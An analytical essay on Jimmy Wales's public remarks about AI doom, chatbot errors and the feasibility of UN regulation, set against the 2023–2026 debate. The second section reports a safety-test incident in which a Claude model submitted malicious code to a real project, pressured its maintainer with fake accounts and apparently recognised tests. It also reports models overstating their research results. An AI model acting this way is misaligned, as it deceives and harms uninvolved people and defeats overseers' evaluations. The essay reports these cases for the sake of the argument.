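# Jimmy Wales on AI Existential Risk and AI Regulation

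## Jimmy Wales and the 2023 debate about AI catastrophe

Jimmy Wales is an American internet entrepreneur who co-founded the online encyclopedia Wikipedia. Since 2023 he has also commented publicly on how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is and whether governments can regulate it. His two best-known remarks on the subject date from the autumn of 2023. In the BBC's *Is it possible to regulate artificial intelligence?* he compared a United Nations (UN) regulator for AI to a UN regulator for the image editor Photoshop. Two months later, he warned against "really lazy alarmism" about AI, as Axios reported in *Jimmy Wales*. At the time, AI researchers, company heads and politicians were arguing in public over whether AI could wipe out humanity.

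### Wales's background

Wales, born in 1966, was a financial trader before Wikipedia, which went online on 15 January 2001, according to Big Think. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jimmy Wales*, he says he had watched programmers share code under free licences, which let anyone copy, change and redistribute a work, even for profit, and thought the same method would suit an encyclopedia. His first attempt, Nupedia, put every article through a seven-stage academic review and produced very little. Wales gave up on his own short biography of the economist Robert Merton because sending it to eminent finance professors felt like being back in graduate school. Wikipedia dropped the review and let anyone edit, and he says volunteers got more done in two weeks than Nupedia had in almost two years.

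That history probably matters for his views on AI. Wales saw a system with expert gatekeepers fail and an open one succeed, and he has spent the two decades since defending the open one, sometimes against governments. "We've never bowed down to government pressure anywhere in the world," he told Fridman, an AI researcher who hosts the podcast. According to the BBC, he has spent many hours explaining technology and free speech to politicians, and he thinks many of them understand the internet poorly.

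Wales is not an AI researcher. He told Thoma (2026) in *Jimmy Wales*, an interview first published in Fortune's Greek edition, that he uses AI extensively and programs as a hobby, though he is "not particularly skilled" at it. He knows first-hand how language models get facts wrong, because he has tried them out on the work Wikipedia's volunteers do. That experience makes him a useful source on the reliability of chatbots, but it gives him no special authority on what much more capable systems might do.

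Wales has also been fairly open about two possible sources of bias, his optimism and Wikipedia's ties to AI companies. He told Big Think that he calls himself a "pathological optimist" because he can have "blind spots about problems", and that he likes to have a few colleagues who worry more than he does. AI companies train their models partly on Wikipedia's text, and Axios reported him saying that Google already pays for certain data services. Neither fact counts against his arguments, but his remark about blind spots is relevant when he plays down a danger.

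### The terms of the debate

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A future in which people survive but lose all say over what happens to them would also count. "Doom scenario" is an informal term for an account of how AI could bring this about. Many doom scenarios involve superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every intellectual task. Fraud, discrimination and false news can do great damage without being existential risks, and people who doubt the doom scenarios often worry a good deal about these harms.

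A large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Davies's *AI doesn't herald the end of Wikipedia, says founder* records the fair, short description Wales gave a London audience: such a system is a "giant probability model that predicts the next word" and has no idea where it got its information. A hallucination is a false statement that the model presents as fact, often in a plausible form.

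A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and building one usually takes a company with very large computing resources. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that fix how it behaves) anyone can download, run on suitable hardware and modify. Open release gives more people access and helps independent research, but nobody can reverse it. *Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank CFG, warns that others can alter a released model to bypass its built-in safeguards.

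Much of the trouble in the 2023 debate arose because a model can be both frontier and open-weight. A rule for frontier models can apply to just a handful of companies, but once a model's weights are public, the rule has to cover everyone who downloaded them.

### Warnings and dissent in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its success drew major investment and set off a race among the big technology companies, as Taylor (2023) described in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking developers to pause work for six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Taylor counted 1,100 prominent technologists and researchers who had signed it, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By September it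 had more than 30,000 signatures.

No pause followed. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that technology executives had kept going because they were caught in a "race to the bottom". On his account, a company head may want to slow down but not dare to do it alone.

The second public warning was a single sentence, published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, and reproduced in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* Its signatories held that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as risks of comparable scale. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, according to DigitalRosh's *Statement on AI Risk*. They included the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

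A sentence that short can attract people who agree on little else, because it contains no probability, no explanation of how extinction would happen and no policy. Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, signed it. When Fortune (2026) asked her three years later how likely extinction was, she answered "It's not zero" and said anything more precise would be a guess. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, has put the odds at 10% to 20%. The signatures show that many informed people took the danger seriously in 2023, but they show very little about how large those people thought it was.

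People worried about AI catastrophe mainly argue that AI may come to exceed human abilities before anyone knows how to control it, and that a mistake at that point could be final. The historian Yuval Noah Harari gave a popular version of this argument at the CogX Festival in London in September 2023, where Wales also spoke. Harari argued that AI, unlike earlier inventions, can make decisions, and that it is developing too fast for people to adapt. He also answered the objection that people had feared steam engines and aeroplanes too, and things had turned out fine. In his view, they turned out fine only after a century or more of terrible mistakes, and with AI humanity may not survive long enough to correct its mistakes. Hinton, who has the technical standing in the field that Harari lacks, said disaster could come from people using AI to do harm or from AI systems acting on some will of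 their own.

By then the worry had spread well beyond specialists. Taylor (2023) reports in *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree* that almost half of the chief executives surveyed at a Yale meeting that summer believed AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. The survey shows what executives thought, but it is weak evidence about the risk itself. Taylor also reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell complained at CogX that the technology industry had held off regulation for so long that officials were now "running around like headless chickens".

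Other prominent researchers strongly disagreed. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner, set out his objections in an interview that Gizmodo summarised in *Meta’s Chief AI Guy Says Don’t Regulate Us*. He said that current systems could not plan or truly reason, and did not learn even as well as a cat. He argued that human-level AI would need several conceptual breakthroughs, so regulating for existential risk in 2023 was like regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them. LeCun expected machines to become smarter than people eventually, but he denied that this would make them want to dominate, because he said intelligence and the wish for power do not go together even in humans.

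Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who co-founded the Google Brain research group, focused on politics. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reports his argument that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. He argued that this fear would lead to licensing, which would "crush innovation", though he favoured "thoughtful regulation". The Decoder's *What is the real risk of AI moving forward* reports a similar warning from LeCun that regulating open research could leave a few companies in control of the industry.

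Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the existential threat. This is a good answer to the charge of bad faith, at least in his own case. But it doesn't settle whether licensing would protect large companies, and Ng's suspicion about motives is not evidence either way about the danger. Musk's reply to Ng seems more useful because it bears on policy. He wrote that the risk lay in supercomputer clusters costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage". If that is right, a government could regulate the largest developers and leave small ones largely alone.

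LeCun's claim about what AI could not do described the systems of 2023, and *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* describes later systems as substantially more powerful than the original GPT-4. His point about intelligence and domination does not depend on the date, but it does not rule out Hinton's other scenario, in which the bad intentions come from the people using the AI.

Not everyone fitted into these two camps. Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023), a post from the organisation behind the Firefox browser, rejects the choice between "unbridled optimism" and "existential fear". It favours regulation aimed at demonstrable harms, open-source development and more competition, and objects to proposals to use extinction risk as a reason to shut down open-source AI. Wales appears closest to this group because he signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*.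 LeCun and Ng signed it too, but so did critics of the industry such as Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, and the signatories described their own views as "sometimes divergent". His signature therefore doesn't show that Wales shares LeCun's opinion of what AI can do.

### When and where Wales spoke

The table lists the main occasions from 2023 to 2026 on which Wales spoke about AI's risks, its failings or its regulation.

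| Date | Venue | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Lex Fridman Podcast | Wikipedia's history; ChatGPT's errors and its possible uses for editors |
| 13 July 2023 | OpenUK press briefing | The European Union's proposed AI Act |
| September 2023 | CogX Festival, London | Hallucinations; how near uncontrollable technological change might be |
| September 2023 | BBC article | Regulation of AI by the United Nations |
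| Week of 30 October 2023 | Joint statement published by Mozilla | Openness and AI safety |
| 13 November 2023 | Web Summit, Lisbon | Reliability of chatbots; alarm about AI |
| Undated, about 2025 | Big Think interview | The promise of AI; limits to the growth of language models |
| April 2026 | Agents of Tech interview | AI and its risks |
| 22 June 2026 | AFP interview, London | Hallucinations; AI and the editing of Wikipedia |
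| 16 August 2026 | Fortune interview with Thoma | Trust; hallucinations; AI and knowledge |

Wales spoke at the launch of a report by OpenUK, a British body that promotes open technology, on 13 July 2023, according to Lwin (2023) in *State Of Open*. Speed (2023) reported his comments on European law a few days later in *Wikipedia co-founder warns that the USA could run away with AI development*. The joint statement is undated, but Mozilla's post of 7 November dates the signing to the previous week, when Britain was hosting its AI Safety Summit. Big Think's interview is also undated. In it, Wales describes Hassabis's Nobel Prize, awarded in October 2024, as recent, and the introduction calls *The Seven Rules of Trust* his new book, as TIME (2025) still did in November 2025.

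The record contains little about what Wales thinks about extinction. Axios's account of his keynote interview at Web Summit, a large conference, runs to a few short paragraphs. Speed quotes him directly in a single sentence. In the BBC article, the reporter rather than Wales explains the point of the Photoshop comparison. The longer interviews deal mostly with Wikipedia and trust. The part of the Fridman conversation about ChatGPT covers licensing, credit for sources and invented quotations, but not extinction.

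Wales does not give a probability of catastrophe in any of these published remarks, or work through the argument for extinction step by step. He came closest at CogX, where the subject was the singularity, which Davies explains as a point at which technological development becomes uncontrollable and irreversible. "I don't think it's that close," Wales said, then added that AI had surprised him many times. He said he didn't know whether people should start smashing computers. He sounded much less confident there than in his remark about alarmism two months later.

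Wales may have said more on air. In January 2026 he discussed regulation on a podcast, Prospect's *Elon Musk vs Wikipedia* (2026), and in March he discussed AI's influence in a television appearance, GZERO World's *In Wikipedia We Trust?* (2026). The missing probability is therefore weak evidence about his private opinion. It does mean that any complete case against AI doom attributed to Wales is partly a reconstruction, in which the premises come from his interviews and someone else supplied the steps between them.

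## Why Wales discounts AI doom, and the harms Wales considers real

Wales's warning against alarmism comes from the opening night of Web Summit in November 2023, and it probably wasn't about extinction. Axios quotes only the words "really lazy alarmism" and doesn't say which alarms he meant. Marioni (2023), in *Elon Musk's X is 'not really a great source of truth'*, quotes him at greater length from the same evening. Wales says that whenever a new technology comes out, "there's a really easy lazy alarmism that can happen", and gives the auction site eBay as an example. He says people panicked in its early days because somebody was selling a gun or a baby there. Then everyone learned that users report such listings and eBay takes them down, which Wales called "actually not that exciting".

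He then went straight to ChatGPT, which he called amazing to play with but "pretty bad" once you really start to use it. The organiser, Web Summit (2023), published highlights of the talk that cover Wikipedia's free licence and ways AI might help its editors, but do not mention doom. In the published accounts, Wales does not say the phrase refers to extinction, so anyone who quotes it as a verdict on extinction is adding that meaning.

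The argument behind Wales's eBay comparison is that a new technology looks frightening before people have found ways to handle its abuses, and that finding them is often fairly easy. Wikipedia works this way too, since volunteers undo bad edits after they appear. But fixing problems after they appear only works if somebody notices them and can still reverse them. Nobody could reverse an extinction, as Harari argued. The approach also looks unreliable for ordinary chatbot errors, because Wales's main complaint is that people don't notice them.

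He had come closer to addressing the experts' warnings five months earlier, on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said experts were giving a lot of warnings, then added, "I'm not that worried, but I'm a pathological optimist." He gave no reason beyond his temperament and moved on to the problem of spam.

### What Wales has forecast

Wales has made separate forecasts about how accurate chatbots will become, how long people will keep an advantage over AI, and how near superintelligence is.

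In June 2023, Wales told Fridman he hoped AI models would be much more accurate within "three to five years", by the time of "ChatGPT 5, 6, 7". He wanted a model that would admit it didn't know something instead of being "so eager to please". On 22 June 2026, he told the news agency AFP that newer models had reduced the problem of hallucinations but that it remained "very, very bad", according to TechCentral.ie's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (2026). By his own judgement, then, accuracy was still well short of what he had hoped for, with up to two years left in the period he gave.

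Axios paraphrased Wales as saying at Web Summit that humans would keep an edge on AI for at least the next 20 or 30 years. In its headline, Axios put humans 20 years ahead, which is a different claim. Axios also didn't specify what the edge is in. In the same sentence, it wrote that the future of knowledge will always involve "serious effort" by people, so Wales may have meant research and writing rather than intelligence in general. If he meant intelligence in general, he was forecasting that people would stay ahead until at least 2043.

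By about 2025 he had a more technical reason for expecting slow progress. He told Big Think that language models had "at least temporarily hit a wall in terms of scaling". Scaling means improving a model by training it with more computing power on more data. He said scaling had produced strong, steady gains for a while, but the latest versions were "incrementally better at best", and further breakthroughs seemed necessary. He also said it was too early to call language models a dead end.

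Wales gave his fullest answer about superintelligence in April 2026, on a video podcast episode that its producer summarises in WebsEdge's *Agents Of Tech*. Asked whether superintelligence was close, he said he was a tech geek and no expert in AI. He said he listened to his friends Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Both think superintelligence needs fundamental breakthroughs first. Wales added that they might be wrong and that things were moving quickly, and he quoted an old tech industry saying: "People tend to overestimate the short run and underestimate the long run."

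Deferring to experts is reasonable for someone in Wales's position, but Marcus and Hassabis offer less reassurance than one might expect. Marcus shares his doubts about scale, and in World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"* he explains why the field is quietly abandoning the "just scale it" hypothesis. But Hassabis expects the breakthroughs fairly soon. According to a February 2026 headline in LatestLY, he predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, within five to eight years. That would be between 2031 and 2034, at least nine years before the human edge Wales predicts would run out. The two forecasts may not be about the same thing, although the immunologist Derya Unutmaz argued on a later episode of Agents of Tech that what Hassabis calls AGI is really superintelligence.

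Hassabis also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. His colleague Lila Ibrahim told Fortune in August 2026 that it would still "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk". So a person can believe superintelligence needs further breakthroughs and still take the danger seriously.

### The implied argument

The following steps are a reconstruction from Wales's remarks, and he might not accept them.

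1. Current language models predict words and often get facts wrong. Wales says this in almost every interview.
2. Superintelligence is not close and needs fundamental breakthroughs. Wales says this too, mostly on the authority of others.
3. Only superintelligence, or something near it, could cause an existential catastrophe. None of his published remarks contains this premise, but the argument needs it.
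4. AI therefore poses no existential danger at present, and alarm about one is premature.

The third premise looks weakest. Hinton's scenario in which people use AI to do great harm requires a system good enough at one dangerous task, and such a system could still be bad at biographies.

Even if the premise holds, the conclusion is about the present, and little follows from it about the size of the overall risk. If, for illustration, there were a 90% chance that superintelligence arrives this century and a 10% chance that its arrival ends in catastrophe, the overall risk would be 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, whenever in the century it arrived. A later date would reduce the risk only if people used the extra years to lower the 10%.

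The date is also uncertain. Someone whose best guess is 25 years might still see a one-in-ten chance that superintelligence arrives within five. If its arrival carries the same 10% chance of catastrophe, the risk over the next five years is 1%, which is high for an event that could kill everyone. Wales said that Marcus and Hassabis may be wrong, so he can hardly rule out the early dates.

Distant timelines do support a more modest claim about when and how to regulate. As LeCun argued in 2023, if superintelligence is decades away and will depend on ideas nobody has had yet, rules written for it today may well be the wrong ones. Someone could accept this and still think the long-run risk is quite high.

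Wales's emphasis seems to have shifted during 2026. In May he opened a talk by describing how powerful models "poised to change the world" could run on a device as small as a smartphone, as paraphrased in King's College London's *The 'most absurdly optimistic project' at the heart of the modern internet* (2026). He returned to alarmism in November. Zazoom's *Il papà di Wikipedia attacca i colossi dell'IA* (2026), an Italian extract from the news site Quotidiano.net, reports him saying that open-source models are only a few months behind frontier ones, and that part of the alarm about them is an old anticompetitive habit of would-be monopolists. This was a new argument for Wales, who in 2023 had answered alarm by pointing to how poor ChatGPT was. He was now praising how good open models had become and questioning the motives of the people raising the alarm. Like Ng's similar charge in 2023,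 this leaves open how large the danger is.

### The forecasts against the evidence of 2026

Recent test results contradict the idea that language models had hit a wall, if it means that progress would be slow. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made up of interactive puzzles. When it launched, people could solve all the puzzles and frontier models scored under 1%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026). Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

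We can't tell from these scores whether the gains came from scale or from new methods. Wales could have been right that scale alone was running out, since he said "temporarily" and expected further breakthroughs. But a jump from under 1% to 70% is more than "incrementally better at best", and for anyone worried about the danger, the speed of progress matters much more than its cause.

The results in mathematics are even clearer. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson (November 2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The conjecture, open since the late 1970s, is that some algebraic quantities take too many additions and multiplications for any computer to calculate efficiently. In *VP ≠ VNP*, complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (November 2026) called its proof "for now, the most important computational complexity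 result of the year". A month earlier OpenAI had released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, which settles half of a Millennium Prize problem. A committee of outside experts accepted that proof in November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans (November 2026) in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*.

If Wales's forecast that humans would keep their edge for 20 or 30 years covered work of this kind, it was wrong about at least some of that work within three years. If he meant only the careful writing of reference works, he can still defend the forecast, and he does. Valledaostaglocal.it's *Intelligenza artificiale, fondatore di Wikipedia* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he was still calling AI unreliable for writing articles.

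AI can prove a famous conjecture and still get a minor biography wrong. This is probably partly because software can check every step of a formal proof, while no program can check a minor politician's date of birth if the only record is in a local archive. Wales told BBC Science Focus in *Elon Musk?* that 40 years ago he would have expected the first AI able to write English to be dull and factual. Instead, it turned out to be poor at facts and "surprisingly good" at brainstorming. His expectation was nearly the opposite of what happened, which is a reason to be cautious about any forecast of this kind, including his.

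A result from the research group Epoch AI fits his view better. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence about the ability to invent. The test matters because AI that could make its own research breakthroughs might reach superintelligence quickly. If Marcus and Hassabis are right that fundamental breakthroughs are still missing, the result suggests that these models could not yet make them without people. However, the test covered only one task and provides little evidence about how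 much AI speeds up research when people direct it.

All of this is evidence of what AI can do, but a very capable system need not be dangerous. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is more relevant to the question of danger. In a July 2026 test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), says that no harm resulted. The testers had left internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off, so ordinary users would not have encountered the model in this condition.

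The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, even though the model, when asked separately, often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

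The incident was far from an existential catastrophe, and it doesn't show that the model had a goal of gaining power. But it is evidence against inferring that a model is harmless because it is weak at facts. A model far below superintelligence deceived people and attacked a stranger's project while carrying out a task, regardless of whether it could have listed Taylor Swift's discography correctly.

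### Falsehoods that look true

Wales worries most about errors that people are unlikely to notice. In his interview with Thoma, he pointed out that a chatbot claiming Taylor Swift was the first person on Mars would fool nobody, but one that gets a relative's name wrong or invents a plausible album might well fool people. He also said the error rate rises as the topic gets more obscure.

Wales gave Fridman a first-hand example from June 2023. That morning a Wikipedia user had objected to an item on the site's front page, which quoted a comparison of a Black American football player to a Lamborghini. The user cited research finding that people compare Black athletes to inanimate objects far more often than other athletes. Wales asked GPT-4 for cases of someone comparing a white athlete to a fast car. It gave him a plausible essay on why such comparisons are common in sport, but no cases. When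 he asked for specific examples, it gave him three, with the correct names of real athletes and their contemporaries. He searched for every quotation and found that none of them existed.

He had turned to GPT-4 because the question was hard to put to a search engine. Invented answers do the most damage in such cases, because few people will bother to check them. If he had trusted the reply, he could have brought three false pieces of evidence into a discussion about race.

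The second example comes from the German Wikipedia. A new editor was adding references to books with ISBNs, the numbers that identify published editions. The ISBNs were wrong, which at first looked like a series of typing errors, but the books turned out not to exist. The editor had used an AI tool to produce the references without realising that it could make up books. Wales told Thoma that it was a good-faith mistake, and that the editor apologised and was not banned.

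Wikipedia guards against false claims mainly by demanding sources, but here the AI tool had made up the source. At Web Summit, Wales had suggested that AI companies should make their services cite sources for the facts they state. The German case shows that this helps only if the cited work exists and somebody looks it up.

Wales tests new models by asking about his wife, Kate Garvey, who once worked for the British prime minister Tony Blair. Dudley-Nicholson's *Plausible mistakes* reports that he told an audience in Brisbane that one tool invented the name of her business partner, and others incorrectly listed various politicians, journalists and family friends as her husband. It's a good test because she is well known enough to have left some record, but not so well known that a model would learn the facts about her through repetition.

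Wales gave no error rate with his "very, very bad" of June 2026, and it would be a mistake to infer one. He says a single figure would mislead, because a model could do well on celebrities and badly on the obscure subjects that fill much of an encyclopedia. His standard is also stricter than most. A model that is wrong once in 20 answers may be fine for brainstorming, but it would do enormous damage if it wrote millions of articles. Wikipedia's rules reflect that standard. Since March 2026 they have barred editors from using language model text to write or edit articles, with exceptions for polishing an editor's own prose and for help with translation, according to InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026). Wikipedia later blocked an AI agent called TomWikiAssist for editing without permission.

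### Other harms he names, and some he leaves out

He also worries about deliberate deception, though somewhat less. In 2023 he described to Fridman spam in which AI reads a person's LinkedIn profile and writes an email plausible enough to get past the filters. He also discussed fake photographs, such as the one of the Pope in an expensive puffer jacket, and predicted that people would come to care more about where a picture came from, which would help established news organisations. That would do little for someone who opens a spam email, because it relies on readers looking for a trusted name. He was still discussing deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) in June 2026, in WSJ Leadership Institute's *Wikipedia Founder Jimmy Wales on AI, Misinformation and Rebuilding Trust* (2026).

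Bias can also pass from Wikipedia into the models. Wales told BBC Science Focus that, by the figures he had seen, Wikipedia and Reddit are the two largest sources of training data for most language models, and that men dominate both sites. Careless developers, he said, could "blindly go and reinforce existing biases". He also thinks AI could help find such bias, for instance by showing that articles on Nobel-winning economists tend to mention the women's families but not the men's.

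Wales has said much less about personal information. In April 2026, Agents of Tech asked him where people would draw the line with AI. He cited OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks for its user, and said he felt people would accept AI that gets things done but object when it misuses their personal information. However, an agent often needs access to someone's messages and accounts to be useful at all. Wales was predicting public attitudes and did not describe a case of misuse.

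Wales also expects AI to disrupt work considerably. In Brisbane he named long-haul truck drivers and junior lawyers among the first people it would affect, though he has repeatedly said the details are hard to predict.

The harm that affects Wikipedia most directly is the cost of running its servers. AI companies send automated programs to collect its articles, and Wales told AFP that "hammering us with millions of requests costs real money". Donors give about $10 on average, and he told Thoma that it isn't reasonable for them to subsidise large technology companies. He doesn't object to the companies training AI on the articles, which Wikipedia's licence allows, but he wants them to pay for orderly access. Several have signed agreements, and Wikipedia has started to block some of those that misbehave. Wales is speaking for an organisation with money at stake, but his complaint is specific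 and the companies could settle it fairly cheaply.

Nearly all the harms Wales lists are ones that Wikipedia's volunteers deal with or that ordinary chatbot users might encounter. His published interviews do not mention AI-aided cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the closest he comes to either is the personalised spam he raised in 2023. This omission matters because these are the main ways people could use AI to cause mass harm without superintelligence, and his remarks about weak chatbots and distant breakthroughs do not address them.

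## Why Wales says the UN cannot regulate AI

In the BBC article of September 2023, Wales argued that too many people were already building AI for an international body to control them. This argument doesn't depend on chatbots being unreliable or superintelligence being far off. If he is right, a UN regulator would fail even if AI were extremely dangerous.

### What Wales told the BBC

The UN Security Council had held its first meeting specifically on AI's dangers that summer. Secretary-General António Guterres spoke about cyberattacks, malfunctioning systems, misinformation and the interaction between AI and nuclear weapons, and said that failing to act would be a dereliction of duty. He was now setting up a High-level Advisory Body to look into what global regulation might be needed. The body had not started work, so Wales was objecting to a general idea before any plan had been drafted.

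Only a few sentences of the article are in Wales's own words. The reporter opens by asking whether AI can be kept under control, and writes that Wales considers the belief that it can akin to "magical thinking". Only the quoted words are Wales's. Everything else he says in the article is about regulation, though the reporter's sentence on its own could be read as a warning that AI will escape human control.

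Wales then complains that politicians and their aides often have a "weak understanding" of the internet and of what they can achieve there. He goes on to say that the idea of a body like the UN regulating AI "is like suggesting the UN regulate" Photoshop. The reporter adds that Wales thinks such regulation would be "pointless", and gives his reasons only at the end of the article, mostly in paraphrase.

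### The argument and its missing premise

Put in order, with the wording traced to its source, the argument runs as follows.

1. Politicians often misjudge what they can achieve online (Wales, quoted).
2. International bodies overestimate the role of giants such as Google in the spread of AI products (the reporter's paraphrase).
3. Outside those companies, countless programmers use AI software whose basic code is freely available (the reporter's paraphrase).
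4. "Tens of thousands of individual developers" are building on it (Wales, quoted).
5. Regulation of them "is never going to happen" (Wales, quoted).

Wales's argument here is about what regulators can do. He does not claim that AI is harmless, and his five steps would give someone who accepts Hinton's 10% to 20% odds of extinction more reason for alarm.

Wales's conclusion that regulating AI is pointless also depends on the assumption that a regulator could control AI only by controlling those individual developers. Neither he nor the reporter states this assumption. If a few companies make the models that everyone else builds on, a regulator could regulate those companies instead.

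Reinhard Scholl, the physicist who founded the UN's AI for Good programme, made roughly that argument in the same article. He called regulation "a no-brainer" and compared AI to cars and toys, whose makers have to meet safety rules. According to Fortune (2023), Stuart Russell made a similar case that month, calling for red lines that would put a company at risk if it crossed them. Neither proposal requires tracking down tens of thousands of programmers.

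But Scholl's big worry was that AI would let users design a biological weapon without knowing much physics or biology. A safety rule for manufacturers helps with this only if they can build a model that stays hard to misuse after someone downloads it.

The claim about free code is true, but code costs little compared with training a language model. In a mailing-list discussion that Logan joined earlier in 2023, one developer wrote that the basics took 60 lines of code, and that people were running Meta's Llama model on consumer laptops. Those 60 lines produce nothing useful without trained parameters. People with laptops could build on Llama because Meta had already paid to train it in data centres, so the big companies probably matter more than Wales suggests.

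Pierre Haren gave the BBC a different reason to expect regulation to fail. He had researched AI for 45 years and led the team that installed IBM's Watson system for customers. He said countries such as North Korea and Iran would not recognise rules on AI, and called regulating them "pie in the sky". He disagreed with Wales about ChatGPT. Haren was "flabbergasted" by it and thought it made "high-level analogies", while Wales found it poor.

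*Defeatism on AI regulation is counter productive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a general case against this kind of pessimism. The EU, China, Japan and South Korea have all passed laws on AI, and rival powers agreed on rules for nuclear weapons at the height of the Cold War. The nuclear example supports both sides, since North Korea built a bomb anyway, but 182 states have signed comprehensive safeguards agreements, according to the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). A rule that a few states ignore can still be worth having, unless one violator can do most of the damage.

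### How far the Photoshop comparison holds

Photoshop and open-weight models are both general tools that are hard to police once people have copies, and their makers can't foresee every use. Willison (2024) quotes a fuller version of this argument from the developer Jeremy Howard, who said that the creator of a model can't prevent all harmful uses any more than the developer of a web browser or word processor can, and that making creators liable would leave only big companies able to build such tools. He wanted governments to regulate high-risk uses, such as those in healthcare and criminal justice.

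François Chollet, who created the first ARC reasoning test, likened limits on the computing power behind a model to limits on the size of databases. "It's pointless and it won't age well," he wrote, in a comment that Willison (2023) reproduces. He too was willing to regulate some harmful applications. Regulating applications would address part of the problem Wales raises, because a hospital that uses AI is easy to find, but it would do little about an anonymous criminal.

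Photoshop is an odd example for Wales to choose, though, because it is a commercial product from one company, Adobe, and public authorities have influenced it. Adobe includes software from a group of central banks that stops users from opening scans of many banknotes. Adobe does this voluntarily, and a counterfeiter can use another image editor. Still, the central banks restricted a general tool by working with its maker, without regulating its users.

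A UN Photoshop regulator sounds absurd partly because it couldn't work, and partly because nobody expects a doctored photograph to kill millions of people. The comparison is therefore persuasive partly because it assumes that AI won't do that much harm either. Wales's argument about individual developers supports only the claim that regulation couldn't work.

Image editors and frontier AI models differ most in what it takes to make a new one. A small team can write an image editor, but training a frontier model takes scarce chips and data centres too large to hide easily. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI found that none of the top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country. It called this a rough proxy, because most of those clusters lack the chips that advanced AI needs.

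Wales's remark drew little response. OODA Loop, a technology and security site, carried the opening of the BBC article without commenting on the remark. A Sri Lankan newspaper's reprint stopped before the passage on individual developers, so it included his comparison but not his argument. Others independently had similar doubts. Three months before the BBC article, Durrani (2023) asked in *Regulating AI will slow the pace of science*, a Physics World column, whether regulation was possible "now that the AI genie is out of the bottle".

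### Following one model from training to misuse

The table uses Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as a test case. The first four rows follow the model's real history, and the last two describe what someone could do with a copy.

| Stage | What happens | Where a rule could bite |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Moonshot buys or rents large amounts of computing power | Licences for chip sales and for renting out computing power |
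| Training | Moonshot chooses the training data | Duties on the developer, such as leaving out dangerous material |
| Release, 23 October 2026 | The model comes out, but the public cannot yet download it | Safety tests before the weights go public |
| Publication of the weights, 4 November 2026 | Anyone can download a copy | A ban or conditions on publishing, imposed beforehand |
| Modification | A stranger retrains a copy on hacking material | Almost nowhere, except at sites that host modified copies |
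| Attack | The stranger uses the copy against a company | Criminal law, if the police can find the attacker |

Moonshot did act at the training stage, removing material on cyberattacks to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cut the new model's gain by about a sixth, from 57.5 percentage points to 48.

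So a developer can make a model less useful to attackers before anyone downloads it, and a regulator could require that. Judging by these figures, the benefit would be modest. Much of a model's hacking ability probably comes from its general programming ability, which no developer wants to remove. Since 4 November, anyone with suitable hardware has also been able to try to train the model on the missing material.

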